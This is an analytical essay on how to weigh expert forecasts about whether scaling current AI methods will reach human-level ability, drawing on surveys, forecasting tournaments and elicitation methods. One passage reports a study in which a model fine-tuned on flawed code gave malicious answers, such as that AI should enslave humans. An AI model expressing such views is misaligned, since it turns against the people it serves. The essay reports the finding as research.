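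Forecasts about tests can also be checked, but more slowly, and the result usually concerns a new test and a changed recipe. Forecasts about human-level ability get hardly any feedback, because there is no undisputed success yet and the failures so far are inconclusive. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so nobody can measure it until it is known whether some of the events happened.

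These differences matter for the fifth premise, because a track record can turn one person's intuition into evidence for someone else. Suppose a researcher has judged 200 proposed changes to a model's training, backing 70 of the 100 that helped and 30 of the 100 that didn't. If a colleague thinks a new change has an even chance of helping, and then hears that she backs it, he should raise his estimate to 70%. He doesn't have to share her hunch or know what it is based on.

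The fifth premise is therefore false as a general claim about intuition. It is much stronger for the central judgement in the scaling dispute, which is whether a recipe will reach human level. This is because a researcher's judgement may be right, but there are no past cases from which to calculate how much it should change anyone else's view.

### Guessing how experiments will turn out

Even where feedback is good, researchers may be worse at predicting results than their experience suggests. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tested how well human experts and a language model could pick which of two competing ideas from published papers had performed better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, the experts chose correctly 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. The model, which had trained on thousands of earlier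 pairs and could search for related papers, chose correctly 64.4% of the time.

The model's score shows that the descriptions contained useful clues, so this environment has some regularity. The experts had apparently not learned to use it. But they were judging strangers' ideas from short descriptions, and someone who adjusts the same model every week may predict better what will work on that model.

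Researchers also have trouble foreseeing new kinds of behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave some malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. They rated the real results as highly surprising.

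The survey didn't collect probabilities, so it can't measure calibration. But respondents didn't expect the behaviour even when it was shown to them. That task was in one way easier than forecasting, because they didn't have to think of the behaviour themselves.

### Forecasting test scores

In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted scores on AI benchmarks. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was about 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they expected 57%, but the result was 67.5%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI experts underestimated progress by even more than the forecasters had.

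The forecasters did, however, overestimate how quickly image classifiers would become harder to fool. Google's Minerva, which set the MATH record, had trained on extra mathematical text, and it wrote out many solutions to each problem and chose the most common answer. Anyone forecasting its score had to foresee these changes in method as well as the effects of scale.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise between June and October 2022 with 169 people, some of them domain experts and the rest "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting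 tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. They had given the following probabilities to things that then happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
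| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasts were poor, but not as poor as these figures suggest. If the four results had been independent, the experts' numbers would have implied about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening. But all four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so one mistake about that could have spoiled every forecast. On the Olympiad question, both groups' figures were well below the 16% that Yudkowsky had offered in his debate with Christiano.

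In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would reach various milestones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that the researchers expected some modest milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay, to take years, but OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later.

Experts still seem to underestimate AI progress despite repeated corrections. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel of experts whom it questions regularly about AI. In its early results, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a rapid scenario for 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer, and a 28% chance to a slow scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant. The institute said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median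 expert is substantially underestimating progress.

A simple formula might predict better than an expert. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' predictions of outcomes such as academic success and violent behaviour with those of basic statistical models. According to Kahneman and Klein, the models were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the professionals had. One reason is that people often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice.

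Extending a line through past test scores is a formula of this kind, and anyone can repeat it. On ARC-AGI-3, it was more accurate than the intuition of ARC Prize's founders, so the fourth premise is wrong about well-defined tests over the next year or so. Forecasters still need judgement to decide where the line should start, as METR's doubling times showed. To read a date for human-level AI from the graph, they must also decide which score would count as human level.

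Someone can also understand how a field works without being able to predict what it will achieve next. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed this for AI models in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, using questions based on 4,760 scientific results. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when it had to pick the technical approach behind an advance from four options, but only 49% of the time when it had to say whether an advance would happen by a given date. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%. On average, it also predicted that advances would come nine and a half months later than they did. Human experts may not share this weakness, but detailed knowledge of AI doesn't guarantee that they can forecast its progress.

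### Predicting human-level AI

The longest record of predictions about human-level AI shows little sign of skill. *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 predictions of when it would arrive, made since 1950. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to see it. They also concluded that predicting AI meets almost none of the conditions that help experts do well.

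People often cite the paper for another finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported in 2016 that this comparison came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The clustering of dates does not depend on that error, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. People chose to make these predictions in public, and someone who expected AI in 300 years had little reason to announce it.

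Surveying everyone in a defined group avoids that problem. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and got 738 replies in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. Sarma and colleagues report that the 2023 medians were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. These dates should be close, because an occupation is made up of tasks.

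Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap partly by saying that automating occupations also requires economic deployment. But the survey's instructions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. More likely, most respondents had no stable estimate to report, and thinking about whole occupations brought different obstacles to mind. The answers also changed quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for tasks moved 13 years closer and the median for occupations moved 48 years closer.

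The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a similar date for a less demanding milestone, AGI, defined here as a system better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050.

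The experts' record on benchmarks doesn't show how much earlier that date should be, if at all. Someone can underestimate how fast test scores will rise and still be right that test scores are a poor guide to human-level ability. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. Accuracy on the questions that could be checked therefore didn't show which view of the long-term future was better informed.

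### What the 76% believed

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community while a panel of 24 experienced researchers prepared a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). The survey produced the best-known figure on what researchers think of scaling: 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

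The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* treated this as a judgment about language models, although the question covered every current approach. The question set no date or limit on compute, and it did not ask what else might be necessary. Someone who agreed with LeCun that language models are a dead end could answer "unlikely", and so could someone who thought, as Hassabis did in January 2026, that they need one or two more innovations. The 76% shows that few respondents expected scaling alone to be enough, but not how many expected a long wait for human-level AI.

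The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, but only 31% answered those on robots and other AI systems with bodies. If a third of the 475 answered the AGI questions, the 76% would represent about 120 people.

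The report appeared in March 2025, when models that write out long chains of reasoning were still new. Its panel listed long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past events, cause and effect, and an understanding of the physical world among the weaknesses of existing systems. The rise in METR's time horizons has since made the claim about planning much weaker, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have made the claim about memory much weaker for one kind of memory. But continual learning was still on Hassabis's list of unsolved problems in April 2026.

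Recent results in mathematics count against one of the survey's more specific predictions. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques, which manipulate explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. The Google DeepMind and OpenAI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad wrote their proofs in ordinary language, whereas Google DeepMind's silver-medal system had relied on formal logic software to check each proof the year before. Still, a respondent could argue that competition mathematics is a small part of human reasoning, or that a model uses a symbolic technique when it writes and runs a program.

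Nothing since has shown whether the 76% were right. Even a human-level system might not settle the question, because developers have changed their methods since early 2025.

### Moonshine and the twenty-year promise

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He knew more about the subject than almost anyone alive. Researchers at his laboratory had split atoms the year before by firing protons at them. Protons and nuclei both have a positive charge and repel each other, so hardly any of the protons hit a nucleus. Each hit released more energy than the proton had carried, but the protons that missed wasted far more energy in total.

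In London, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech and was irritated by it. He soon realised that neutrons, which have no charge, could easily reach the nucleus and might set off a chain reaction. He applied to patent the idea in 1934 without knowing which element would work, and his own search for one failed. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium splits, and Fermi's pile was running nine years after the speech.

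This story gives little support to the view that scaling is enough, though people usually tell it as a warning to sceptics. Rutherford was right about the method he knew, since firing more protons would only have wasted more energy. His experience gave him good reason to dismiss proton beams, but it didn't extend to methods that nobody had tried. A new idea proved him wrong. Szilard had the central idea within weeks, so the need for a breakthrough doesn't imply a long wait.

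Herbert Simon, whose account of intuition Kahneman and Klein adopted, made the opposite mistake. In 1965 he predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 no machine could reliably recognise a cat in a photograph. He too was speaking from experience, having helped write some of the first programs that could prove theorems and solve puzzles. Those programs worked on small, well-defined problems, and he assumed the same methods would extend to everything else.

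Both men had real expertise and applied it beyond the cases they had learned it from. We can't tell from these two stories which mistake experts make more often, because people remember large errors more than correct judgments, such as the many dismissals of perpetual motion machines.

### Who gets asked and what they stand to gain

Intuitions about scaling also come from people with money and reputations at stake. Companies that build the largest models have to convince investors that more compute will pay off, and many of their employees own shares. The new laboratories working on alternatives need investors to believe that scaling isn't enough. In *Beyond big models*, an article on IBM's website, Brodsky interviews Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study and works at IBM. She argues that larger neural networks won't be enough and that AI should combine them with explicit rules, and she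 describes an IBM project that does this. People with such interests can still be sincere, but those who already believe in a method are more likely to work on it.

Academic researchers have their own reasons to lean toward thinking new breakthroughs are needed. Most can't afford to train a leading model, so they would have little to contribute if scale were all that mattered. The field's history has also made them careful about speculating. According to AAAI, over-promising led to several "winters" in which the field lost support, and many machine-learning researchers later avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". This caution protects a researcher's reputation whether or not it is justified, and it may help explain why experts so often underestimated test scores.

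Who chooses to reply can also distort a survey. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the AAAI report's chapter on hype, 79% of respondents disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. Only 36% of those surveyed answered the questions on this topic, and people annoyed by hype were probably more likely to do so. The chapter warns about this bias.

Critics have made the reverse complaint about the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested in 2024 that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it wrote to every author it could reach from a set of leading venues, hid the topic in the invitation, and paid people to take part. These precautions are sensible, but only about 15% of the people invited in 2023 responded, and the precautions can't show how the rest would have answered.

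Comparing company researchers with academics doesn't solve the problem. Company researchers see results months before anyone else, which should help them forecast next year's test scores. But people who thought in 2020 that scaling was a dead end were unlikely to join a company betting on it, so agreement among company researchers partly reflects who applied to work there.

The same caution applies to the fame of the early believers in scaling. Suppose 1,000 researchers had each picked one of ten approaches at random in 2012. About 100 would have picked the one that later succeeded, and they would now look far-sighted. The real believers deserve more credit than that, because several of them later predicted, correctly, that the next, larger model would also be better than the last. But those successes all support the same claim, that scaling had not yet stopped working.

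Large investments are also weaker evidence than they seem. Sarma and colleagues describe them as informed bets by people with something to lose. These bets show that investors expect better products, but an investor can make a fortune from a system that writes software well and never reaches human level.

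## How to weigh conflicting expert judgements

Even after we allow for money, reputation and self-selection, capable people still disagree about scaling and can't prove that they are right. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Suppose one expert puts the chance that scaling today's methods will lead to human-level AI at 10%, and another puts it at 80%. Ignoring both figures because they aren't measurements would also mean ignoring whatever experience they are based on.

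### Asking a question that has an answer

Expert elicitation means getting carefully reasoned judgements, usually as probabilities, from people who know a subject. Granger Morgan, who teaches engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) that elicitation is neither cheap nor easy. He thinks it makes sense only when the best available research won't settle a matter before someone has to decide, which fairly describes the scaling dispute.

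Vague words make expert judgements hard to compare. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan describes an exercise in which senior members of a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory board put numbers on words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that a member would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000, and some members' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely". The AAAI respondents who thought scaling was "unlikely" to yield AGI may also have had very different numbers in mind.

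The question also has to be precise, and "Is scaling enough?" has no date or test. A usable substitute might be whether, by the end of 2030, a transformer trained by next-word prediction and reinforcement learning, using at most 10²⁸ operations, will complete at least half of a set of 100 software projects that would each take a skilled person a month. This covers only part of human-level ability, and someone would have to assemble the projects, but both sides could see who was right.

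Morgan recommends breaking a question into parts. To find out how long a colleague will take to reach a flight, he would ask separately about the walk to the car, the drive, and the walk to the gate. The obvious parts of the 2030 question are whether anyone will train such a large model by then and whether it would pass. Two experts could both answer 10% and still disagree sharply about scaling. One might think there is a 20% chance that somebody trains the model and a 50% chance that it then passes. The other might be certain that somebody will train it but give it only a 10% chance of passing.

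People also tend to be too sure of themselves. In Morgan's example, the colleague first says the drive takes 45 minutes at most. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers an hour-long drive that made him miss a flight, and raises his maximum to 65 minutes. Morgan asks for the best estimate last, because people who start with one don't move far enough from it. Physicists have been overconfident too. For more than two decades, the recommended range for the speed of light did not contain the value they now accept.

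Finally, experts should give their reasons. Morgan often brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer conflicts with published work. Usually the expert knows the work and explains why he distrusts it. Someone who gives scaling a 10% chance should likewise be able to explain why GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games doesn't raise that figure. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* also requires recording the experts' reasons.

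Asking experts for a date, a number and a reason doesn't guarantee a good forecast. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* compared the available elicitation methods and found little empirical evidence for almost any of the choices an analyst has to make. But specific answers at least make it possible to find out later who was wrong and why.

### Testing the experts

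An analyst can go further and test the experts before deciding how much to trust them. The best-developed way of doing this is the classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain how it works:

1. Besides the questions that matter, experts answer test questions from their own field. The analysts know the answers to these or soon will, but the experts don't.
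2. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers. The truth should have a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 5% chance of being above the highest, and an even chance of being on either side of the middle one.
3. The analysts calculate how likely a well-calibrated expert would be to do this badly by chance. With ten questions, such an expert should expect one true value to fall outside the outer numbers. Three or more would do so only 7% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time.
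4. They multiply this accuracy score by another score that rewards narrow ranges. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the rest get weight in proportion to the product.

Experts can't score well by giving narrower ranges than their knowledge supports, because narrowness scores usually differ between experts by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by factors of thousands or more.

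In a study of the damage that invasive species do in the Great Lakes, nine specialists answered 13 test questions on topics such as the size of the commercial fish catch. The best accuracy score was 0.45, and the worst was about two billionths. The study's method for combining their forecasts divided all the weight between two of the nine. Those two specialists' combined forecast scored 0.93 on the test questions, while an equally weighted combination of all nine scored 0.04.

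That comparison is biased towards the method because it used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. A fairer check uses some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to judge them. On this check, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. But Cooke is assessing his own method, and nobody had the true answers to the questions that mattered in any of the 33 studies.

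The studies are most useful as a warning against giving a forecast about scaling extra weight just because a famous researcher made it. Of about 320 established experts, only 87 had an accuracy score above 0.05, the level below which statisticians usually reject a hypothesis. Colson and Cooke also report that when experts rate one another, the ratings follow experience and publications but not performance.

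#### Whether the test would work for scaling

Questions used to test experts have to resemble the ones they are consulted on. Colson and Cooke rule out general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than anyone else and their answers don't predict how well they will do in their own field.

Analysts could ask experts to predict next year's benchmark scores, or the result of a large experiment that a company has run but not published. They could also show experts the scores of the smaller models in a series such as Delphi, which van Adrichem and colleagues used, and ask them to predict the score of a larger one. At least for models trained with the same recipe, this would test the skill that many people in the dispute claim to have.

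The step from there to human-level ability is much larger. Colson and Cooke's ideal subject for expert judgement is something like the toxicity of a new substance in humans, where measurements from other animals may be available. Nobody has measurements from other AI methods that reached human level. The two sides also expect many of the same test results, so the expert who says 10% and the expert who says 80% could both earn excellent scores. The classical model could fairly exclude overconfident experts, but it couldn't choose between these two. According to Sarma and colleagues, there is also no empirical basis for deciding whether to give more weight to AI researchers or to skilled forecasters.

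### Combining 10% and 80%

Someone who needs a single number has to combine the two forecasts by some rule. Three common rules give the results below. The second column shows how they change if the first expert is far more confident.

| Rule | 10% and 80% | 0.1% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 45% | 40% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 40% | 6% |
| Average with weights of 1 to 3 | 62.5% | 60% |

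When we take the plain average of two experts' probabilities, we assume that one of them has the right picture of AI and that each is equally likely to be the one who does. On that assumption, it makes little difference whether the pessimist says 10% or 0.1%, because the other expert's estimate still contributes the same amount to the average.

The geometric mean method first converts the forecasts into odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111, and an 80% chance is odds of 4. The square root of their product is 0.667, which is a probability of 40%. This treats each forecast as a reading of the same evidence, with errors that should partly cancel. It gives extreme forecasts a lot of weight, so a single expert who says 0% forces the result to 0% whatever the others say. Giving them that weight is sensible if experts say 0.1% only when they have excellent grounds for it, but overconfidence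 is so common that they often lack such grounds.

With the plain average, the result also depends on whether the forecasts are averaged before or after they are updated on new evidence. Suppose a result is twice as likely if scaling is enough as if it isn't, so everyone's odds should double. The experts move to 18% and 89%, and the plain average of their new forecasts is 53.5%. Averaging the old forecasts first and then doubling the odds gives 62%. With the geometric mean of the odds, either order gives 57%. Someone who prefers the plain average can remove the discrepancy by also giving more weight to the expert who thought the result more likely.

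Using weights of 1 to 3 assumes there is a reason to trust the second expert three times as much as the first, such as a better record on test questions. The choice of weights often matters more than the formula used to combine the judgements. Here, a geometric mean with the same weights gives 62%, nearly identical to the weighted average.

#### Why a hundred experts may count as two

All three rules assume that the experts have much the same evidence. If they don't, averaging can be badly wrong. Suppose two researchers both started at 50%, ran separate experiments, and each moved to 80%. Each experiment multiplied the odds by 4, so together they should multiply them by 16, which gives 94%. If both researchers had read about the same experiment, the right answer would still be 80%.

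The same problem limits how much anyone can learn from a large survey. Suppose *n* experts are equally reliable and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred experts are worth about nine. With 0.5, they are worth about two, and asking a million more would make almost no difference.

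Nobody has measured this correlation for forecasts of human-level AI, but there are reasons to think it is high. Researchers learn from the same papers, follow the same benchmarks and often work for the same few companies. Sarma and colleagues warn that laboratories and forecasting communities also share friends and incentives, which can lead them into the same errors. Letting experts discuss their answers may make this worse. In the Delphi method, panel members see one another's positions and revise their own over several rounds. According to a passage quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, they often move towards the supposedly leading experts rather than the best arguments.

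#### The case against combining them

Morgan generally prefers to show the range of opinion because, he says, when experts have different theories of how something works, a combined forecast may not represent anyone's view. The combined forecast of 45% in the example represents neither expert, since one thinks scaling will probably fail and the other thinks it will probably succeed. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, similarly suggests that wide differences may reveal separate schools of thought, and that analysts may do better to work out the implications of each. For scaling, this would mean making one plan in case current methods are enough and another in case they aren't. But a person with one budget must still decide how much to spend on each plan, and that requires a probability or something very like one.

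### Whether to move towards the other side

An outsider can pool the experts' estimates, but the researcher who said 80% has to decide whether to change her own estimate after learning that a colleague she respects says 10%. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Philosophers disagree about what peers should do when their conclusions differ.

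On the conciliatory view, a researcher who disagrees with an equally qualified colleague should move a long way towards the colleague's opinion. David Christensen gives the example of friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each owes $43, while another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. It would be odd for the first to stay confident merely because the $43 was her own answer. Adam Elga defends a strict version in which peers give each other's opinions equal weight, so a researcher who gives a claim an 80% probability would end up near the middle after learning that one peer gives it 10%.

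Arithmetic gives some support to averaging conflicting forecasts. Suppose one expert puts the chance that scaling is enough at 10% and another puts it at 80%. Each forecast is penalised by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if scaling is enough and 0 if it isn't. If scaling is enough, the two forecasts have an average penalty of 0.425, while their midpoint, 45%, has a penalty of 0.303. If it isn't, the figures are 0.325 and 0.203. In both cases, the midpoint has a lower penalty than picking one of the two forecasts at random would have on average. Picking the better forecaster would give a lower penalty still, if there is some way to tell who that is.

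On the steadfast view, she may keep her opinion if she reasoned well. Thomas Kelly, one of the main critics of equal weight, points out that peers can have the same evidence without handling it equally well. If the evidence supports 80% and her colleague has misread it, moving to 45% takes her away from the right answer because of his mistake. But she can safely use this argument only if she can tell that the mistake is his. He is just as sure that it is hers, and how certain people feel is a poor guide to how skilled they are.

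A researcher's hunch is hard to weigh because it may rest on something she can't put into words. Peter van Inwagen, who thinks free will is incompatible with determinism, had this problem with David Lewis, who knew all the same arguments and disagreed. Van Inwagen couldn't believe he was being irrational, so he supposed he must have some insight he couldn't pass on. An experienced nurse might say the same about a sick baby, and be right. If the researcher has spent years watching large models train and her colleague hasn't, their evidence differs, and she has some reason to hold firm. But he may have spent those years studying how children learn, and have a hunch of his own that she can't share.

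In the scaling dispute, it is often unclear who counts as a peer. Elga observes that people on opposite sides of a moral dispute such as abortion usually disagree about so many related matters that neither side regards the other as equally reliable. The same may be true of LeCun and believers in scaling, who also disagree about what intelligence is and what tests measure. Sarma and colleagues compare the field to what the historian Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic science, whose members lack shared standards for what counts as evidence. Without such standards, both sides have an easy excuse to dismiss their opponents. Christensen proposes judging an opponent's reliability on grounds independent of the dispute, and experts' answers to test questions could provide some.

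In practice, people who disagree don't seem to move much toward each other's views. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and domain experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion.

What a researcher works on can also differ from what she believes. She could tell a government that the chance is 45% and still spend her career on the idea that her hunch favours. If every laboratory acted on the same pooled forecast, they might all choose the same approach, and nobody would try the ones with a 10% chance. The field therefore benefits from stubborn researchers, provided that they don't present their commitment to an idea as a forecast.

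### Forecasting from a paradigm's age

A forecaster who distrusts everyone's intuition can start from a base rate, meaning how often or how quickly similar things have happened before. The blogger Scott Alexander does this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), where he answers people who say that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He accepts for the sake of argument that it needs one, and asks how long a new paradigm should take to arrive.

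He uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that things that have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. The transformer was nine years old, so he expects about nine more years before an equally revolutionary advance, with a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he estimates sixteen years, with a 25% chance of one within about five.

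Alexander doesn't derive these figures, but they follow from a simple assumption. Suppose that people today are looking at the transformer's reign from a random point within it. The fraction *f* of the reign that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If *a* years have passed, the whole reign lasts *a*/*f* years, and the wait still to come is *a*/*f* − *a*. This is longer than *t* only if *f* is below *a*/(*a* + *t*), so

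chance of waiting more than *t* years = *a*/(*a* + *t*)

With *a* = 9, the chance of waiting more than nine years is 9/18, or 50%, and of waiting more than three is 9/12, or 75%. The formula also gives a 10% chance that the next such advance is more than 81 years away.

The result depends heavily on which past advance is the right comparison. All the dates below come from Alexander's own list of landmarks.

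| An advance as big as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

LeCun expects the missing idea to lie within deep learning, while Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, so they should use different rows of the table. Choosing a row requires the kind of judgement that the method was supposed to replace.

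It is also doubtful that people ask about the next paradigm at a random point in the wait for it. They may ask mostly when the present paradigm seems to be failing, which would tend to make the remaining wait shorter than the formula implies, or during a burst of excitement, which would tend to make it longer. By the same formula, scaling's run of successes since GPT-3 came out six years ago would have an even chance of lasting six more years.

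Alexander considers the objection that the easy discoveries come first, so each new paradigm should be harder to find. He replies that fields also attract more researchers as they grow, which tends to keep the gaps between advances roughly constant, and that AI has grown extraordinarily fast. The gaps in his list have shrunk from 43 years to 7, then 5, then 2. This may show that progress is speeding up, or only that recent advances look bigger now than they will in 50 years.

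He also argues that a new paradigm would spread quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the large computers now exist. This is plausible for a paradigm that runs on the same chips and learns from the same text as current models. A system that must learn from something other than text might need data that nobody has collected.

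The biggest gap in the argument is that an advance as important as the transformer might not lead to human-level AI. If only half of such advances would, the chance that the next one arrives within three years and leads to human-level AI is 12.5%, not 25%.

Still, the calculation supports Astral Codex Ten's main point, that needing a breakthrough doesn't imply human-level AI is decades away. Anyone who thinks it does should explain why the next breakthrough will take so much longer than the last. A base rate is a good starting point for people who admit they know little, but an expert who claims to know more can depart from it by saying what she knows.

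### Acting without an answer

#### Ignorance doesn't favour either side

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted human-level AI within a few years, based on a graph that placed an automated AI researcher about six orders of magnitude of compute above GPT-4. Vox Media's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong* asks why the gap should be six orders of magnitude rather than five, seven or ten. The article is equally critical of sceptics who keep naming tasks they say language models will never do, because someone then gets a model to do them years, or sometimes only months, later. If nobody understands which problems larger models will solve, nobody can confidently predict whether they will gain a particular ability. The article quotes Yudkowsky, who thought AGI by 2027 was plausible because "we are too ignorant to rule it out".

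A sceptic can fairly answer that people know too little to rule out many things, and that most bold predictions about technology fail. A claim that something unprecedented will happen soon should therefore start with a low probability. This is a good reply to anyone who treats "possible" as "likely". But a believer in scaling can appeal to a different base rate, since predictions that the next model would be better than the last have usually come true.

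Not knowing whether scaling is enough doesn't make the chance 50%. Two people who know the same amount about AI can reach different numbers depending on how they divide the possibilities. Someone who uses "scaling is enough" and "scaling isn't enough" might give each a half, while someone who uses "scaling is enough", "one new idea is needed" and "several are needed" might give each a third.

#### The burden of proof depends on the cost of a mistake

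Each side tends to say that the other must prove its case. Courts assign the burden of proof partly by asking which mistake would be worse, which is why a criminal conviction requires stronger evidence than a claim for damages. The same reasoning applies to decisions about AI. Suppose that preparing for human-level AI to arrive within ten years costs *C*, and that being unprepared for it would cause a loss of *L*. If preparation would prevent all of that loss, it is worthwhile when the chance that human-level AI arrives within ten years is above *C*/*L*.

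| Cost of preparing, as a share of the loss | Prepare if the chance is above | At 10% | At 40% or 45% | At 62.5% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One twentieth | 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One quarter | 25% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One half | 50% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nine tenths | 90% | No | No | No | No |

The experts' disagreement makes no difference in the first and last rows, and the choice of pooling rule matters only in the third. A government could therefore spend less time estimating the exact probability and more time estimating what its preparations would cost.

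People also disagree about *C* and *L*. Sarma and colleagues point out that anyone who assumes a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. They add that the harm from excessive caution is real but easy to overlook. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones and hold back AI tools that would be useful for defence, and no one can count the inventions that were never attempted. A fair calculation has to include these harms in *C*. *C* and *L* affect only what we should do, not how likely a disaster is.

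#### Plans that work in both worlds

Some measures are worth taking whether or not scaling is enough. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments hire people with technical expertise, learn to test AI systems and keep track of what they can do. These steps would be useful whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, even if it uses a design nobody has thought of yet. Other measures suit only one forecast. Strict near-term safety rules make sense if human-level AI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it is distant.

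The timing of a response can also depend on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would have security measures take effect as soon as a dangerous ability appears in a laboratory, while help for workers could wait for signs in wages and employment. But governments would need to prepare unemployment insurance and retraining years earlier. Sarma and colleagues also doubt that fixed thresholds for triggering policy would work, since AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy.

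Sarma and colleagues admit that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations in a plan meant to suit every scenario won't be ready in time, and a government that spread its money evenly will regret it. They recommend starting at once with whatever can be done quickly.

An AI company has less room for compromise, because compute used on a larger version of the present recipe isn't available for testing new ones. But hedging may sacrifice little performance. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as compute to the power −0.15, so a company that took 10% of the compute from its largest training run would raise that part of the loss by only about 1.6%. It could then test a new design at a tenth of full scale. Extrapolating from there to full scale is about as far as Lourie and colleagues found their scaling laws could be trusted.
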